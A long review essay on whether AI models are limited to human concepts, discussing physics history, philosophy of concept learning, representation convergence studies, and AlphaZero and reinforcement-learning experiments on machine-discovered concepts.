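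The problem was the light that a hot body gives off. Classical physics assigns every mode of vibration the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The number of modes grows with the square of the frequency, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a new constant. The average energy of a mode is then

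*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1).

When *hν* is a tenth of *kT*, this is 95% of the classical value. When *hν* is ten times *kT*, it is less than 0.05%, so the high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite.

Balani and Panda conclude that a thinker abandons a rule when keeping it takes too many resources. By their criterion, a system can generate a new axiom only if ∂*E*/∂*ε* > 0, meaning that the physical resources an operation uses (*E*) increase with the system's error (*ε*). A language model with fixed weights uses no more computation to produce a wrong answer than a right one. They cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 100% on familiar physics tasks and 17% on unfamiliar ones. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how unsure it was about the next token, was nearly the same for both, differing by 0.011 nats.

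The two papers support the same conclusion, but their arguments seem to conflict. Zahavy says that Einstein had almost no error to respond to, whereas Balani and Panda say that an intolerable error forces the jump. If Zahavy's history is right, it is hard to see how Balani and Panda's criterion allows for Einstein's jump.

Their history is also shaky, and they disclaim expertise in it. The infinite total, which physicists call the "ultraviolet catastrophe", did not motivate Planck and only got that name in 1911. In October 1900, new measurements at long wavelengths contradicted the radiation law he had been defending. He found a formula that fitted them, and introduced the energy units some weeks later while trying to derive it. This still supports the point that he didn't need a body in an elevator. But it makes the discovery look more like a response to data, which both papers say induction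 cannot explain.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from energy and computation to concepts. Planck's brain did not use infinite energy when a theory predicted an infinite quantity. He cared about the contradiction, and a system can give weight to a contradiction without using extra energy. The entropy result shows that one model estimated its own reliability poorly. That is a real defect, but it does not show that the model cannot form a concept. The criterion also applies to a model only while it produces text with fixed weights. During reinforcement learning, failed attempts change the weights, and a coding agent that keeps working until its tests pass uses more computation when it is wrong. Balani and Panda have not tested whether a system that met their criterion would produce better hypotheses.

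### Concepts that no existing test rewards

Even if a model comes up with a useful new concept during training, Cao and Yang doubt that a fixed verifier can identify it as worth keeping, a problem they call the verifier gap. The verifier scores answers to problems that people can already state. Much of a new concept's value may lie in problems that nobody can state without it. The verifier's scores don't reflect that part of its value, so training does little to preserve the concept.

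"Gene", one of the concepts they list, shows what they mean. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant drew the first map of genes along a chromosome, using how often fruit flies inherited certain traits together. No examiner in 1850 could have put "How far apart are these two genes?" on a test, because nobody yet had the concept of a gene.

Cao and Yang separate this from verification that is slow. A drug candidate may need years of clinical trials, but researchers know beforehand what would count as success. A developer can respond to slow feedback with patience, money or better simulations, but none of these helps if no one yet knows what success would look like. The two difficulties often occur together. In 1866, anyone with a garden and a few seasons to spare could check Gregor Mendel's ratios in peas, but no one had a standard for judging the use of his hereditary factors in mapping chromosomes.

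They think two familiar substitutes for a verifier are inadequate. One rewards a concept for compressing the data, but it measures compression in a language that someone fixed beforehand. Their own test of a useful primitive has a similar limitation, since it needs a list of tasks. The other substitute, artificial curiosity, rewards a system for seeking experiences that it is learning to compress better. This is a better substitute because it rewards improvement, but it still scores a concept on the system's current experience.

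Cao and Yang sort AI systems into four levels by how much of this a system does for itself. A system on the lowest level only gives answers. One on the second level proposes candidates and improves them against a fixed verifier, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does with algorithms. One on the third can expand its vocabulary within limits, as DreamCoder does. A system on the top level would revise both its concepts and its standards, but they find no clear example of one.

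The gap is narrower than this suggests, because many great concepts also solved problems people had already posed. Universal gravitation accounted for known orbits. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, recalls that Évariste Galois introduced groups of permutations to settle which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written with roots. A judge who cared only about that question would have rewarded him. So a fixed verifier can favour new concepts if its problems are hard enough to need them, even though it doesn't measure most of their later uses.

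One could also score a concept by its fruitfulness, meaning how much interesting structure follows from it. Gangloff thinks this helps with only half the problem, because someone first has to decide what kind of thing to score. Alan Turing's 1936 paper began by treating a clerk who follows a rulebook as a mathematical object, and he had no list of candidate objects to search. Counting consequences is also not enough, because an empty definition can generate endless trivial theorems. The score therefore needs a judgement of which results matter, and that judgement is most of what was missing in the first place.

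People have no verifier for the future either. Cao and Yang suggest that science partly gets around this by having many researchers follow their curiosity. Most of their ideas come to nothing, and the community finds out later which ones were useful. A large population of AI systems with a good shared memory might work the same way, as long as it kept apparently useless concepts for long enough.

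### Language made in conversation

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career studying how such communities decide, argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026) that intelligence belongs to human groups more than to individual brains. No single speaker owns English or controls how it changes, and each specialist science has its own sub-language, which newcomers learn by immersion. Scientists at the frontier face things they have no words for and work out new words together, and in his view a model that only reads what they publish takes no part in this.

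Collins's first example is BACON, a program credited in the 1980s with rediscovering Kepler's laws. It found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what was data and what was noise. Collins, writing just after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, accepts that machines can outdo people in what he calls closed spaces, where the rules or the data are settled. He includes chess, mathematical problems, protein folding and much of molecular biology, so the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not count against his argument.

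Collins's best evidence is a study of how experts decide which papers to ignore. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all declined to pursue it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists their reasons, which include an unknown journal, an unknown author, a circle of people citing one another, and a style that felt wrong. Most of the knowledge behind these judgments comes from years of talking to colleagues, so a model that had only the paper, with its clear text and competent equations, would lack it.

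They also discuss a trick version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but models succeeded about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people discussing the trick online or patching the models by hand, not to better reasoning. That could be right for one famous puzzle, but the explanation is hard to test because it could be applied to any success after the fact. It also fits poorly with the puzzles that Shi and colleagues generated, which had made-up words, proven answers and no online discussion to copy.

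A bigger difficulty is that, in Collins and Thorne's own account, conversation mostly sorts ideas. A novel insight can come from anything between individual brilliance and chance, and experts then argue over it until a consensus forms. A model could therefore supply the insight and leave the arguing to people. Something like this may already be happening. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger, who had been unimpressed by earlier versions of ChatGPT, made a significant discovery working with colleagues and a more powerful version. Collins could answer that the physicists, as members of the expert community, knew which question was worth asking and whether the answer mattered. On this view, the community is a verifier whose standards change as its concepts do, which is close to what Cao and Yang say machines lack.

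The exclusion is also not permanent. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of speech once people know each other, and a laboratory could let a model read these and listen in on meetings. They write that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such talk. The difference matters a good deal for a forecast, because only "cannot" would rule out access for future models.

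### What would remove each limit

Zahavy proposes training AI in a simulated world that obeys consistent physics and lets the AI intervene. If he is right, a system trained this way should propose physical axioms that an equally capable text-trained model cannot. He would be wrong if a text-trained model reached the equivalence principle from what physicists knew in 1907, without the answer appearing in its training data.

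Balani and Panda would expect the simulated world to achieve little by itself. They propose chips that let a model keep learning while in use and that take more energy to correct larger errors. They say it would count against the stronger form of their criterion if such a system became better at estimating its own uncertainty but produced no better hypotheses.

Cao and Yang argue that a richer world does not close the gap if the reward stays fixed. They want training that gives credit for useful changes of representation, memory that keeps unproven concepts, and evaluators that change along with the concepts. But a system that can revise its own standards can succeed by lowering them, so it still needs an outside check, such as whether experiments turn out as predicted. For concepts about the physical world, that check again requires slow verification.

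Collins's argument implies that none of this will be enough at the frontier until machines take part in researchers' conversations. His gravitational-wave study suggests a way to test this. One could give a model years of a research group's meetings and messages, show it new papers from the fringe and the mainstream, and compare its judgments of them with the group's. A harder test would be whether the physicists started using a term the model had coined.

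## The arguments that human concepts are not a ceiling

The arguments for a ceiling rely on a contrast between machines, which inherit their concepts, and people, who form their own. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people cannot learn basic concepts either. Anyone who rejects the ceiling can use his argument to ask what people do that a machine could not.

### Building new concepts from old ones

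In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor started from what he took to be the only available theory of how anyone learns a concept. On this theory, learning a concept is like working out the rule a teacher used to sort cards into two piles. The learner guesses a rule, checks it against more cards, and keeps it or tries another. If the rule is "red and square", the learner can guess it only if they can already think "red and square". Learning can therefore show them which rule is correct, but it can't enable them to think of a rule they were unable to think of before.

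Fodor concluded that conceptual primitives are innate, not learned, and that experience at most triggers them. He held this even of "carburettor", which most readers found absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to say where the argument goes wrong. If it is sound, all of physics since 1680 is a recombination of concepts that people were born with, and recombination can achieve far more than believers in the barrier suppose. If it is unsound, people can learn new primitives, and believers in the barrier have to explain why a machine can't learn them the same way.

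Lerchner argues that people get their primitive concepts from a physical process of experience, not by testing guesses. If he is right, Fodor's argument doesn't apply to them. But this answer depends on Lerchner's claim that a concept needs someone to experience it, which is the most disputed part of his case.

The psychologist Susan Carey gives a different answer in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She argues that children do acquire a new primitive when they learn to count. Infants start with two ways of representing quantity. One keeps track of individual objects, exactly, but only up to three or four. The other covers larger quantities roughly, so that an infant can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 9. Neither can represent exactly seven. The child gets there by a process that Carey calls bootstrapping:

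1. At around two, the child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" and so on, much like a nursery rhyme. The words are placeholders. The child knows their order but not what they mean.
2. Over the next year or more, the child works out "one", then "two", then "three", by matching each word to a number of objects that the exact system can track. A child who has only reached "one" and is asked for three toys will hand over a fistful.
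3. The child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and infers that this is true of the whole list. "Seven" now means one more than six.

Scientists use placeholders too. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what a gene was. Biologists used the term for decades before they knew that genes are made of DNA.

Critics of Carey focus on the third step. They argue that to infer that each word means one more than the last, the child must already be able to think "one more", so Fodor's puzzle still applies. Lance Rips and colleagues added in 2006 that a child's experience with small numbers fits other rules equally well, including one in which the numbers start over after some point, so something in the child must already favour the ordinary numbers.

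In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman presented a program that searched for short rules connecting sets of objects with number words. It could recognise sets of one, two and three objects, find the next number word in the list, and build rules that refer to themselves. As it saw more examples, it learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn, then jumped to a rule for the whole list. Fodor could correctly reply that this rule was expressible from the start, because the programmers had supplied every ingredient. But any general-purpose programming language can express every computable rule, so expressibility sets almost no limit on a machine. A real learner also has to find the rule with the time and computation it has. Cao and Yang's second condition for a useful primitive, that it brings some task within a fixed search budget, addresses this limit. Fodor may be right about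 what a learner can express and Carey about what it can learn in practice, but the second question matters more for forecasting AI progress.

A language model could plausibly follow much of Carey's sequence. Pretraining teaches it how words relate to each other, which is all it needs to learn the placeholders in the first step. In Shi and colleagues' puzzles, models reasoned correctly with made-up terms defined only by a set of rules. For the second step, a model would need a substitute for the child's object tracking. Images might work, as might programs that the model can run and inspect. The third step is to draw an analogy between two orderings, which current models do easily.

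But the child has help that a model at the frontier of science would lack. Adults already have the concept of number, and the list of number words they teach has the right structure built in. Nobody can give a model such a list for a concept that no one has. Johannsen managed without this help, but he had breeding experiments to work from and a community that kept using his word. A term that a model coins in one conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it or trains on it. Lerchner would also say that a model never gets past the first step, because it can only define its placeholders with other symbols.

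### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the knowledge AI can gain from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025). They think developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that existing data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies, because these lie beyond what people know.

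"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives an example similar to the 1680 model. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To move beyond each way of thinking, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles. This argument is close to the view of Genewein and colleagues.

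Silver and Sutton propose changing four things about how AI systems learn. An agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's models mostly have short, separate conversations. It would act on the world through instruments and machines as well as text. Its rewards would come from the measured consequences of its actions. It would also plan by predicting those consequences. The planning would use whatever internal language worked best, because Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

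The change of reward is most directly relevant to whether human concepts are a ceiling. When people rate a model's answers, they usually judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. If a strategy is better than they realise, they will mark it down, so a model trained on their ratings can't discover it. Rewarding measured outcomes avoids this problem. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the agent's reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, and a strange exercise plan would earn a high reward if it improved those measurements.

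Someone still has to decide which measurements count. Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level scheme in which people state broad goals and report how satisfied they are, and the system learns from this which measurements to use and how to combine them. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this would work, for instance when two measurements conflict. A version of Cao and Yang's verifier gap also remains. People already had concepts of heart rate and hours of sleep, and instruments to measure them. An agent might form a new concept of fitness because it helped to improve those numbers, but it would not be rewarded for anything the concept revealed that the numbers leave out.

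People who believe in the barrier can accept most of this, and Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar remedy. But they call it a paradigm shift that "may be required" and think such shifts are hard to predict. Silver and Sutton think that the shift has begun and that existing algorithms are already a strong enough foundation. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

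Developers have since moved some way in this direction. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have started to use at least as much computing power as pretraining. But most of the reinforcement learning in these stages uses tasks whose answers a program can check in seconds, which is very different from having an agent spend years in a laboratory.

The two sides differ less on concepts about the physical world than their titles suggest. Genewein and colleagues describe an "embodied bottleneck", meaning that someone has to test a new physical concept against reality, which can happen only as fast as chemicals react and organisms grow. Silver and Sutton likewise note that new drugs need real trials, however cleverly an AI designs them. They count the delay as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI systems' self-improvement. So even if experience removes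 the ceiling, it might do so slowly wherever the experience has to be physical.

### What the human record holds that nobody uses

A model might also find concepts in human data that people have overlooked. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, reaches this conclusion from a rather gloomy view of science. He compares science to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly making whatever small change reduces the error fastest:

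*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − *η*∇*C*(*f*ₜ).

Here *f*ₜ is the scientific framework at time *t*, and *η* is how quickly scientists absorb changes. *C* measures a framework's shortcomings, combining the phenomena it can't explain, the difficulty of calculating with it, and how far it obscures what is going on. The process stops at a framework that no small change would improve, even if a very different one would be better. Nobody can calculate *C* for a scientific framework, so the equation is only an analogy, but it illustrates the worry that science could get stuck in this way. Habits of thought, familiar notation, careers and funding all keep scientists near the framework they have.

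A model trained on the results would presumably stay there too. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox (unrelated to Carey's bootstrapping), and it is essentially the abstraction barrier. He gives five reasons to think it isn't fatal.

His first reason is that the record includes approaches that scientists abandoned. In 1878 William Kingdon Clifford published an algebra that handles lengths, areas and rotations in one system. Physicists adopted a simpler vector calculus instead, and Clifford's algebra stayed obscure until David Hestenes revived it in the 1960s. In Hestenes's version, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism reduce to a single equation.

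Mabrok's strongest example is the lift on a wing. The standard equations for frictionless flow around a wing have infinitely many solutions, each with a different amount of lift. For over a century engineers have picked one by requiring the air to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, a rule known as the Kutta condition. The rule gives no answer for a wing without such an edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and Cody Gonzalez picked the solution with a minimum principle from Heinrich Hertz's nineteenth-century mechanics, which the pioneers of aviation could have used but did not. The Kutta condition is a special case of their method, for wings with a sharp edge.

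A model that has read both the forgotten mechanics and the modern problem could look for such matches on a scale no person could. Farmer's episode, in which a model recognised a structure from cosmology in a diagram about gravitational waves, is a small example of what Mabrok has in mind.

The second reason is that papers also record what current theories fail to explain. A model might find a common feature in several unsolved problems, and so locate a weakness in the framework before anyone has a replacement. Mabrok's other reasons concern how an AI would use the record. An AI has no career or reputation to protect, can manipulate formal systems without being attached to their usual interpretation, and could develop alternative sciences from different starting points. For example, researchers could ask it to build physics on Gottfried Leibniz's idea that space consists only of relations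 between things.

Believers in the barrier can fully accept the first reason, because matching an old tool to a new problem is recombination. Mabrok himself says that it connects existing formalisms and doesn't generate new ones. He gives a reason to expect that a lot of valuable recombination remains undone, though it's hard to say how much. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron uses matrices that obey the rules of Clifford's algebra, and Dirac arrived at them independently. If scientists tend to reinvent neglected ideas when they need them, the abandoned approaches that remain may be less useful than Mabrok hopes.

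The claim that AI doesn't inherit the habits that keep scientists within existing frameworks is less convincing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what scientists write, including which approaches they take seriously and which they dismiss as unfashionable. A model can consider an unfashionable approach when asked, but its first suggestion may well be a fashionable one. The published record of failures also has gaps. Astronomers published the anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before anyone could explain it, but many researchers never publish experiments that simply don't work. Mabrok also warns that AI could give scientists less reason to leave existing frameworks, because most AI for science makes work within those frameworks faster and more productive.

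### Whether any efficient learner would find the same concepts

Someone could also accept that models are tied to human concepts but deny that this limits them much. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that abstracting usually means summarising the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and a few other quantities are enough to predict how it will affect a distant thermometer. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

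Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result about when one mind's concepts must be available to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two separate chunks of a gas, but they may explain them with different internal concepts. Alice uses temperature, which has two important properties:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk tells her nothing more about the other.
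- **Redundancy.** She can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

Bob's concept, whatever it is, must also account for everything the two chunks have in common, including the temperature, so anyone who knew the value of his concept could work out the temperature from it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use the complete state of either chunk as his concept, so Alice's concept is guaranteed to follow from his only if she can recover it from each chunk separately.

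The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually have the same majority. On average, seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

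Wentworth and Lorell point out that a concept with both properties doesn't always exist. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions, which limits how far it applies to superintelligence. An AI that predicted gases as well as physicists do would have the concept of temperature, or something it could be calculated from. But the AI might also predict things that physicists can't, using concepts they lack. The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect that good human concepts will survive, but not that they will be enough. Engineers still use Newton's force and mass, and general relativity reproduces his gravity as an approximation, but physics would be much worse off without Einstein's concepts.

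A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post in which Wentworth introduced his research project, points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, although it now seems entirely natural. The commenter suggests that we might be living in a "pre-0 culture" with respect to some concept that a superintelligence will find. In reply, a defender of the project accepts that not every mind uses every natural abstraction, since a tribe on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. The defender claims only that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two minds that both have a concept of snow will have the same one. That would help people understand an AI, but it doesn't settle how many of the AI's concepts people would lack.

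The same commenter distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", which says that compact summaries work well, from a "unique" one, which says that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. Science gives plenty of support to the first. Another commenter's description of traditional Polynesian navigators counts against the second. These navigators follow a voyage by tracking a third island against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators also found Western maps extremely hard to interpret. Polynesian and Western navigators crossed the same ocean successfully with different concepts of where they were.

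Mabrok's argument also weakens the case for uniqueness. He imagines an alien science that makes the same predictions as ours in a form we wouldn't recognise. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that the aliens could still calculate our temperature, but their own concepts might be far easier to work with. Using both arguments against the barrier requires saying which human concepts almost any learner would find and which are accidents of history. "Tree" and "temperature" seem good candidates for the first group, and the notation of vector calculus for the second.

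### Measuring whether networks converge

The evidence most often cited for convergence comes from neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows correspond to text, images and other data, which all come from the same world.

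To compare an image model with a language model, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and the language model does the same with each caption. The numbers in the two lists mean different things, so the researchers compared which items each model places near each other. For every picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the image model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that match, averaged over all the pairs. If the models had nothing in common, it would be about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models got higher scores.

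In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity between them. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), increase when each item is represented by a longer list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

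Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the calculation many times with the captions shuffled so that each picture had the wrong one. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. For example, if 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.20 and the real score is 0.28, the corrected score is (0.28 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.10. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models seem to agree more about which items are close, but not about how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in scale.

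The surviving agreement is quite coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour in a model may be there only because the set contains nothing closer. With more items, closer neighbours become available, and two models can have different but equally sensible ones. For a picture of a car, the image model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

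Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items. For one image model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one matching neighbour in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. The lower score is still far above chance. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between images and text stayed stable at every collection size. The models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently.

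More detailed captions helped only up to a length of 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference. The trend with ability also weakened when Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models departed from the trend that the 2024 results predicted, though it partly continued on two older measures of language prediction.

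Even this coarse agreement could be explained by the models having learned from similar human material. People photograph things they find worth photographing, and write captions and articles about the same things in the same categories. Models trained on these photographs and texts would agree about cars and churches even if a learner without human data would have divided up the world differently. Shared design also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion adjustable numbers, found that untrained networks with random settings were more similar to each other than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. However, its comparisons use CKA, so the size effects that Gröger and colleagues identified may account for some of that similarity.

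Philosophers have questioned the Platonic reading on other grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that text and image models align, but argues that the underlying reality in the 2024 paper is a probability distribution over events, not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement between models doesn't establish that a single reality lies behind it. The debate about the ceiling depends instead on whether a learner with different data and a different design would still find roughly our concepts.

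Current experiments can't show whether human concepts are close to optimal or whether the abstraction barrier is real and human data confines models to human concepts, because models trained on human data should resemble one another in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to train networks on observations that people had not selected or described, and check whether familiar concepts still appeared. They would also have to look beyond pictures and captions, since two models can agree about which photographs show a car without either having a concept of mass.

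## Whether models go beyond the human data they learn from

Researchers have already come close to running such an experiment, in the very limited setting of the game of Go. AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37 in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. David Silver and colleagues gave its successor, AlphaGo Zero, the rules but no human games, and had it play against itself, starting with random moves (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Before each move, the program searched ahead through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its neural network to predict the result of the search and the winner of the game, which made the next search better. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

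Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse. So in Go, human data did limit a learner that only imitated it, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without that data, exceeded the limit. But the match result doesn't show what AlphaGo Zero had learned, because a program can win by applying ordinary Go concepts more accurately than people do, just as a calculator can outperform people at arithmetic without any new concept of number.

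### Concepts inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, also taught itself chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested its network for concepts that chess players already had, such as material advantage or having both bishops. For each concept, they scored up to 100,000 positions, then tried to recover the scores using a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. This worked poorly on an untrained network, but for many concepts it began to work after about 32,000 training steps. The trained network encoded many human concepts at least in part.

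AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so finding human chess concepts in it is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that different learners arrive at similar concepts. But the method can only find concepts on a list that people wrote. AlphaZero may also have moved away from one of those concepts, the measure of threats used by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. As AlphaZero improved, its internal numbers matched Stockfish's formula more closely at first, then less closely.

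Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were on no list. They represented a concept as a set of weights *v*. Multiplying the weights by the network's internal numbers *z* for a position, and adding up the results, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find such weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and required that

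*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. Among the weights that satisfy this, they chose a set that is mostly zeros. The result may capture a reason for the plan, something that the preferred line has more of at each step. (They reversed the inequality to look for things a plan avoids.)

Many sets of weights found this way are useless or describe something familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was new by trying to rebuild its set of weights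 from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of those left.

They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

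| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but four is a small sample and the gains were uneven. Results got better on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves. When they taught the weaker copy of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and this helped less than training on the concepts. The experiment with the grandmasters had no such control, so the players may have learned how AlphaZero plays in general rather than the particular concepts.

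Whether these are new concepts is also debatable. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues accept this but say that their combined use here was new. In Boden's terms this looks more like combination than transformation. Even so, AlphaZero had no human games to learn from and found combinations that people had missed in centuries of intensive study.

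### A learning rule found by machine

AlphaZero used a learning rule that people had designed. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues used a machine to search for the learning rule.

A reinforcement learning rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. Most human-designed rules have the agent predict something with a fixed meaning, usually the total reward it can expect from its current situation. Oh and colleagues gave their agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning, some about the situation and some about each possible action. A second network took an agent's experience as input and produced targets for its behaviour and predictions. The researchers trained this second network on the experience of many agents in many games, so that agents following its targets would earn more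 reward. This training therefore determined what the extra predictions came to represent.

Oh and colleagues found that the predictions often changed sharply just before important events, such as a large reward or a shift in how certain the agent was about what to do. The predictions contained information about such events that was missing from the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward.

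Agents using the discovered rule scored an average of 13.86 on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games, higher than with any previous rule. A score of 0 represents random play and 1 represents a human player's score, and the average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The search for the rule had used the same 57 games, but the rule also beat the leading human-designed methods on ProcGen, a set of games the search had not used.

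These predictions are perhaps the best candidates for new conceptual primitives in any of these experiments, because they help agents across many tasks and no person defined them. However, the researchers chose to include extra predictions and specified how an agent could use them, and they kept a conventional estimate of future reward alongside them. The answer to Bundy's question about who built the higher space is therefore clearly the researchers. Since the predictions have no known definition in human terms, it's hard to say whether they amount to one new idea or a mixture of several familiar ones.

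### Imitators that outplay their teachers

A model trained only on human data can also outperform the people who produced that data. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in online chess games between weak players. When every player in the data had a rating of 1,000 or lower, the model played at about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95% against them.

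The explanation is that different players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while 25%, 20% and 15% choose three different bad ones. A model that predicts these players perfectly will give the moves the same probabilities. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it plays like an average member of the group and finds the best move 40% of the time. But a developer can tell it to favour likely moves by lowering a setting called temperature, written *τ*, which changes each probability *p* to

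*p*^(1/*τ*) / Σ *p*^(1/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all the moves. At a temperature of 0.5, the model finds the best move 56% of the time, and at 0.1 it finds it 99% of the time. In effect, the model takes a vote among all the players it has learned from, and each player's individual errors are outvoted.

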